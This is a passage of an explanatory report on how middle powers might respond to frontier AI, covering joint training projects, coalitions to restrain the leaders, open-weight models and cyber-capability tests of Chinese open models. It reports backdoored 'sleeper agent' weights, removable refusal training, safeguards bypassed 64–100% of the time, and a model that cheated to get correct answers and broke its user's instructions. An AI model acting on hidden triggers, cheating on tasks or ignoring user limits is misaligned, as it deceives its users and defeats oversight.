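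Some allies might host data centres without developing frontier models, which would add chips for an agreement to count but no new competitor. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht proposes that a country build about a gigawatt of data centres within one to two years in return for a developer's written promise to sell there whatever it sells in the United States. The developer would then have a reason to lobby Washington against cutting that country off.

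Members of a joint project could negotiate as one party if they gave up their separate frontier programmes. If they kept them, the project would add another party to the negotiations. Some proposals go further and would put all advanced AI research under an international monopoly, as the Baruch Plan of 1946 proposed for atomic energy. Rendall and colleagues think these proposals would face some of the obstacles that defeated international control of atomic energy.

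### The case for a joint project

The best-known proposal for a joint project is the November 2025 *Blueprint* by Abecassis and colleagues, whose 29 authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. It argues that countries should pool training because a model costs the same to train whether one country uses it or ten, while the cost of serving it grows roughly in proportion to the number of users. The *Blueprint* projects that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, which would be $660 million each for ten equal partners.

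The *Blueprint* also argues that the partners could recruit the researchers they need. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This figure overstates the available talent because it includes people who left for American companies long ago. The *Blueprint* suggests that good salaries, a large shared cluster and a commitment to responsible development could bring some of them back. The project would have a few central sites, and its managers could act without waiting for every member to agree.

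Cost is the most obvious objection. The $6.6 billion pays for one run, and the *Blueprint* puts the leading cluster at a further $20.6 billion, but neither figure is an annual budget. Leicht's guess of $500 billion over four years is much higher because it covers a whole programme that reaches the frontier. Brookings estimates that even a joint effort focused on industrial AI would need several hundred billion dollars, while existing European and national schemes can plausibly supply only tens of billions.

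The project may also be too slow. The *Blueprint* counted on having five of the planned European gigafactories by 2027. According to Brookings, the European Commission opened the tender only on 30 July 2026. Leicht thinks 18 to 24 months is realistic for a big data centre, so the first would probably not be ready before 2028. European governments are also still competing over where to put the computers and whose company should lead.

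Members of a new project also might not fully control it. The *Blueprint* acknowledges that its plan assumes continued access to advanced chips, many of them from American companies. Washington could attach conditions to the chip licences or put pressure on members through their defence ties. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to countries that had signed a joint American statement on AI. It described membership of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, as incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". According to AAP's *US to tell partners to pick side in AI race with China*, an American official told Reuters that the message was "you can't have it both ways". The immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation, and Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent. But Brookings warns that the wording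 could also cover an independent project by allies.

Abecassis and colleagues expect the partnership to give its members more say in international rules and to encourage safer practices as developers compete for scarce researchers. Both are possible, but the project would have the most bargaining power when it was close to the frontier, and then it would also put the most pressure on the leaders and be hardest to leave out of an agreement. Leicht (2026), in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, reports that safety advocates have hesitated to support European frontier models for fear of creating "another party to the AI race". He calls this a bad reason and objects to supporting the models on economic grounds instead.

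### Could middle powers press the leaders to stop?

Middle powers could instead use their combined influence to restrain the leaders. The most detailed plan is *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI. It argues that middle powers can neither win the race nor protect themselves from a catastrophe caused by someone else, so they have a strong interest in stopping the race.

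Under the plan, members would agree to limits on dangerous AI research, stop selling AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement, and restrict imports of those countries' AI services. Penalties would rise in fixed steps, from tighter export controls to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat dangerous AI research as an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. Members would all act together, which is meant to keep each from leaving punishment to the others.

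The agreement would take effect once its members had 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia easily meet the first condition but have only about a tenth of the world's people. They would need India or several other populous countries, whose interests in AI are different from theirs. As the coalition grew, each superpower could isolate the other by joining it, which is meant to make them compete to join instead of competing to build AI.

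Middle powers control some things that the leaders need. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and South Korean firms make much of the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips. Even Leicht, who opposes using this leverage to restrain AI development, thinks desperate governments might try. Leicht's *The Awareness Gap* lists measures they might take, including export controls on ASML's machines, regulation that reduces AI companies' foreign revenue, and sabotage.

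But he thinks the coalition would fall apart because it has no way to back down and any member could gain a lot by defecting. The United States could offer one country chips and access to its best models while threatening another with tariffs. A member that accepted the offer would gain at once, and would still benefit if the others stopped the race. Leicht adds that when other countries openly try to constrain American companies, safety rules become less popular in the United States. According to the plan, economic isolation may not be enough once a superpower believes superintelligence is within reach. The plan therefore has the best chance of working early, when fewer governments are alarmed enough to join.

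Middle powers may have more influence if the leaders already want an agreement and need help to run it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* concludes that these states cannot individually write treaties that bind frontier developers but can build the systems that support such treaties, such as testing and incident reporting. Most would have to strengthen their own laws first. Only 22% of the provisions in the study are legally binding, and almost none of the bodies that evaluate AI models have the power to act on their findings.

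## Open weights: a substitute for entry, and a different safety problem

A government that worries about losing access to American models can download a Chinese one that is only months behind the frontier. That may make building a national model seem less urgent. But criminals and hostile states can download the same files, which nobody can recall after release.

### What a download provides

Once a ministry has a model's weights on its own machines, no foreign company or government can switch the model off. The American order that led to the June 2026 shutdown of Mythos and Fable worked because Anthropic controlled access to those models. The ministry can also train its copy further on local law or a national language, and use it without sending confidential documents to an outside provider.

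Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of open models' weights and to practise switching to them, because a website or hosting company can withdraw an open model as easily as Anthropic withdrew a closed one. A US presidential memorandum of June 2026 similarly tells national-security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source models from several suppliers and to keep operational control.

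The weights don't show how to make the next model, though. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A country that has downloaded Kimi K3 can therefore adapt it but can't repeat its training. If developers stopped publishing, a stored model that was four months behind the frontier would be sixteen months behind a year later.

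Running a large model also takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends running it on groups of at least 64 linked AI chips. At the late-November price of Nvidia's B300, renting 64 chips around the clock costs about $4 million a year. If one group could serve 20,000 civil servants (an invented figure), serving a million would take 50 groups, or 3,200 chips, and cost about $200 million a year. That is far less than a frontier training run costs, but the country still has to import or rent the chips, usually under American rules.

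### The gap between open and closed models

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models were about three months behind the best closed ones, and in May 2026 it put the average lag since January at four months. The average gap in scores was eight points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Frontier models improve in jumps, so a lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in capability.

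Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated a similar lag of 4.4 months from METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. At that lag, closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can. Task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. The learning equation gives good reason to doubt that the trends will continue, because a follower's faster growth normally slows as the gap closes.

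Raschka's figures, the newest available, measure how many days each open model trails the first public closed model to reach its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December. A government that rejects Chinese models therefore has to accept a lag about three months longer.

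Earlier releases show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind the frontier at release in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Open models have stayed fairly close to the frontier for more than two years, but which country publishes the best one has changed.

### Does a free model weaken the motive to build one?

An example with invented numbers shows how a free open model could change a government's decision to build a national one. Suppose a country has a 10% chance each year of losing access to closed American models, and that losing access would cost it $20 billion. Its expected loss is $2 billion a year, so a national model that removed the risk would be worth $500 million a year. But if a stored copy of the open model would prevent four-fifths of the damage, the expected loss falls to $400 million a year, which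 is less than the national model would cost.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave similar advice in a brief of 22 November 2026. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that the panel described three routes to AI capacity: using existing systems, running or adapting open models, and building new ones. The panel considered the economy-wide productivity gains from frontier models uncertain. It said countries could adapt language models at modest cost with rented compute and carefully selected local data. It added that data was the part most worth reusing but received the least investment.

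The panel's recommendation suits a country that wants better health advice or translation. It is less useful to one that wants independence, because a foreign owner can stop renting out its chips. The panel also said countries that follow it could avoid many AI risks, but a country's choice of model does not protect it from attackers who use a stronger one.

A free model also gives its users no advantage over one another, though two banks or two armies that both download Kimi K3 are each better off than before. A state that wants AI to beat a rival still has a reason to seek a better model. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* says that many national plans do not establish which uses need frontier AI and which need only "good enough" AI.

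Whether open weights can substitute for entry depends partly on how much better frontier systems are than the alternatives. Winter-Levy and two co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, use the term "frontier premium" for the gap between the best systems and open or other cheap alternatives. They combine this gap with the speed of progress to get four scenarios for middle powers, called Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

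In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. More compute brings dramatic gains, the leading companies learn to block distillation and protect their methods, and America's lead over China grows quickly. Washington is then able to keep the best systems from other countries and has reason to do so. An open model would be a poor substitute there, and the three authors suggest that some middle powers should secure a place in the AI supply chain that gives them bargaining power. If the premium is small, an open model can do most of what a national frontier model would do, and a government can spend its money on using AI well.

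The premium depends on the speed of frontier progress as well as the lag. If the frontier rises steadily by 14 points a year, a four-month lag gives a premium of 4.7 points. If progress doubles in speed and the lag stays at four months, the premium doubles to 9.3 points. Governments that watch only the lag could miss a move towards Chokepoint World.

### Can a state count on open models?

*Against Comparative Advantage* argues that countries can't rely on Chinese models in the fields where the frontier matters most, such as defence. The models may reflect the Chinese Communist Party's views. A developer could also hide a "sleeper agent" in the weights, so that the model behaves normally until it receives a particular signal. Running a model on domestic servers stops its developer from reading users' documents, but it doesn't remove a hidden trigger, and researchers have no dependable way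 to find one. These risks are a stronger objection for an intelligence agency than for a school.

Developers may also stop publishing their best models. The essay notes that Meta kept its Muse Spark model closed, partly because it had crossed Meta's internal safety thresholds, and that Alibaba's two latest Qwen models were closed too. A company that gives away a model has trouble earning back the billions of dollars it cost. American companies that sell closed models have a particular reason to hold back. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b two days before it released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the open model scored nine points lower than GPT-5 in Epoch AI's data.

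The trend is mixed. According to Mozilla, a major American lab returned to open weights in the summer of 2026, and the US government debated banning open models but decided against it. Amazon then released Ergo in December. But governments could still cut off access to open models. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that China might restrict its companies' releases, for example if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. If the United States began to decide which Chinese models its companies and allies could use, both a country's main supply of models and its fallback might depend on Washington.

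Open weights therefore weaken the case for entry most in countries that are far behind and mainly want useful services. They weaken it much less in countries that want an edge over a rival or need a model they fully trust for defence, including several of the states best able to build a frontier model.

### Would publication stop the race?

In Gan's model of competing labs, if every lab published all its capability findings immediately, the labs would slow down as much as if they had agreed on a common rule. They would all work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead and win the commercial prize by going faster.

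Publication also changes how much of the danger each lab takes into account. Suppose that if all N labs did a little more research, the total hazard would rise by h and the most advanced AI would arrive τ months earlier. Each month saved is worth r to a lab. When findings are private, a lab that does the extra research alone arrives the full τ months earlier but counts only its own share of the hazard, h/N. Leaving the prize aside, it holds back if

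h/N > r × τ, so h/τ > Nr

When findings are public, the lab's work moves the shared frontier, but only 1/N as far as if every lab had done the same. It then holds back if

h/N > r × τ/N, so h/τ > r

The lab has to share the benefit of speed in the same proportion as the danger, so N cancels out. The racing hurdle, the reduction in hazard that a lab demands before it accepts another month's delay, falls to r. With three labs and Gan's other assumptions, the results are:

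| Arrangement | Racing hurdle per month | Compute used for capability research | Length of the period | Catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private findings | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Private findings, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Complete and immediate publication | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These numbers illustrate the argument and are not forecasts, because the first row is mostly assumptions. The model also leaves out customer income, which would give labs a reason to use less of their compute for research.

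Gan lists three ways in which real publication falls short of the ideal. One is delay, because a lab keeps its lead until it publishes. In Gan's contest, a lab that arrives four months before two equal rivals has a 40% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three arrive together. A rule requiring publication after four months would limit the size of a lead, but a lab would still gain from a lead of one to three months.

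Private research also makes open weights a poorer substitute for entry. The leading American companies keep most of their capability research secret, and even open-weight developers publish only part of what they know. A lab can publish a model while using its private methods to build a better one.

Foreign rivals can also read what domestic labs publish. In the simple version of Gan's two-country model, a follower six months behind closes 13% of the gap each month by learning from the leader. If publication raised that to 20%, the follower would settle four months behind instead of six, and if the leader stopped, the follower could catch up in eight months instead of twelve. Publication might calm the race among American companies while making an American pause harder to sustain. Keeping the research from foreigners would require secrecy, which undermines the idea of open research.

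Each open release also helps other followers by giving them a trained model to build on, a teacher model they may be allowed to distil, and a coding agent for their own research. A state that adapts such a model does not become a frontier competitor, so it adds little racing pressure directly. But the state can start a serious programme from a much higher level than one that has to pretrain everything itself.

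Competition from open models could also affect the race by reducing the value of winning. The research firm SemiAnalysis judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had brought Anthropic annual revenue of more than $65 billion. Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's paid interface at the end of March. According to Mozilla, the best open model was three points behind the best closed one on one index in September and cost 60% as much.

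In Gan's formula, halving the prize's share of the industry's value would cut the hurdle for three labs from 8.3% to 4.5% and the risk from 75% to 49%. But a company that can charge high prices only until an open model catches up has more reason to release its next model quickly. If each month of lead also counted twice as much, the hurdle would return to 8.3%. Cheap open models could slow the leaders down or speed them up, depending on which effect is stronger, and no one has measured either.

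Gan's model is also about AI that escapes its developers' control. It does not cover the deliberate misuse of published AI models, which is the main worry about open weights today.

### Why a release is permanent

A company that runs a closed model can correct it, limit what it does, close an abusive customer's account or turn the model off for everyone. If the company releases the weights, it loses these powers over any copy that someone else downloads. It can publish a safer version later, but nobody has to use that version, and the company can't find and delete the old copies.

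Safeguards are also weaker on open-weight models. Some are separate programs that screen requests and answers, and people who run their own copies can leave them out. Others come from training the model to refuse harmful requests. This refusal behavior is stored in the same weights as the model's skills, so someone who can change the weights can weaken or remove it.

The largest open models need large computers to run, which restores some control over their use. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a letter from the Little Tech Association, which spoke for 179 founders and member companies, arguing that most people will use these models through cloud companies. Those companies can verify customers, keep records and limit use. These measures would stop some casual criminals but not a hostile government with its own chips, and better algorithms will eventually let smaller computers run equally capable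 models.

### What tests of open models have found

Governments, companies and non-profit groups repeatedly tested the leading Chinese open models in 2026. Most of the tests concerned hacking, where testers can check fairly easily whether an attack worked.

The British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3 in July. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in software that runs web pages, compared with 24% for the previous best open model. It never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. It got through a simulated company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models.

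The testers had turned off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so the comparison exaggerates what an ordinary customer could do with those models. Kimi K3's own safeguards made little difference. It helped with both attack development and hacking operations without resistance, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Zhipu's models raised similar concerns. CAISI called the results for GLM-5.2's safeguards and security mixed. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI found that the model refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or "dual-use" biology tasks, meaning those useful for both medicine and weapons. The model was only a few months behind leading closed models on such work. The biology results show that the developer's safeguards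 would not have stopped someone from trying to use the model to make a weapon. They do not prove that the model could help someone make one that works, which also takes materials and laboratory skill.

Japan's AI safety institute found the next model, GLM-5.3, more than twice as capable of producing attack code as its predecessor (日本時事新聞, 2026, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*). The security company Irregular reported that the model completed some multi-stage attacks and, in separate tests, broke instructions (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). A model that ignores the limits its user sets is a risk even when the user means no harm.

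Zhipu had taken more care over this release than Chinese developers usually do. It initially withheld the weights, citing safety. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly withholding weights for safety reasons, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Zhipu said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work.

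Anthropic found that simple techniques got past these safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against protected Claude models (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Anthropic sells a closed competitor, so other testers should repeat the comparison, but the finding fits earlier government tests of Kimi K3.

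### How quickly dangerous skills spread

Open models now gain dangerous skills within months of closed models. Britain's AISI found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. Less than six months later, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities. That was sooner than the 8.5 to 11 months after the announcement that scaling01 had forecast for Chinese models to match Mythos, but the forecast covered general ability, not cyber ability alone. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated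 that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

Anthropic had used the interval to give defenders a head start by first offering Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Pilz and colleagues argue that the delay before a capability spreads gives society time to prepare, and this is a practical example. If open models reach each new skill sooner, defenders have less time. The British institute gave this warning, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, which also reports that open models are much cheaper to run.

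### The case for openness

There is also a strong safety case for openness. Outsiders can examine a published model for as long as they like, without needing the developer's permission or risking the closure of their accounts. Japan's institute and Irregular could test GLM-5.3 directly. Researchers with the weights can also study how a model produces its answers, which customers of a closed model usually can't do. But developers withhold the training data, so outsiders can't check everything that shaped the model.

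Open weights also spread power more widely. In July 2026, a group including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Mistral and Mozilla warned that a few closed models would create single points of failure that outsiders could not inspect. Many of these companies would profit from open models. OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite case about Chinese models in Washington that week, and they would profit from restrictions.

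Restrictions might also fail. Woodward and Rogoyski compare open weights with strong encryption, which the United States tried to keep from spreading in the 1990s. The knowledge spread anyway through research papers and free software, and the government had dropped most of the controls by 2000. The comparison is limited because encryption mainly protects its users and runs on any computer. A government can slow the spread of powerful AI by controlling chips and asking its own companies to delay a release.

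The group's main security argument was that defenders need models as good as the attackers' to find flaws and rehearse their response. This matters most for hospitals, small companies and poorer countries, which may never get early access to a model like Mythos. But they may also lack the staff to use an open model. Defenders have to find a flaw, write a patch and get everyone to install it, and an attacker can still succeed against anyone who hasn't.

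A controlled experiment by Epoch AI shows how much this delay can matter. GLM-5.3 used fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Companies can deliver fixes faster, and open models can help them write those fixes. But software in old medical equipment or power stations may take months to update.

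Events have not yet settled who benefits more. A few weeks after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Nathan Lambert wrote that even an open release of Mythos in April would have been "fine", because little had visibly changed. Then came a wave of critical software flaws that people called "Black October". Lambert responded in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He largely kept to his view, but admitted he was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word. He expects an expensive period of repairs and points out that a flaw is only one step in an attack. A criminal using the Firefox attack, for instance, would also have to get someone to visit a particular website.

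Defenders and users of closed models were looking for flaws too, so the wave does not show that open models caused the damage. It does suggest that even a few months' delay before publication is valuable, but a single developer can't guarantee that delay. If Zhipu had kept GLM-5.3 closed until 2027, Moonshot or DeepSeek might have published an equally capable model first.
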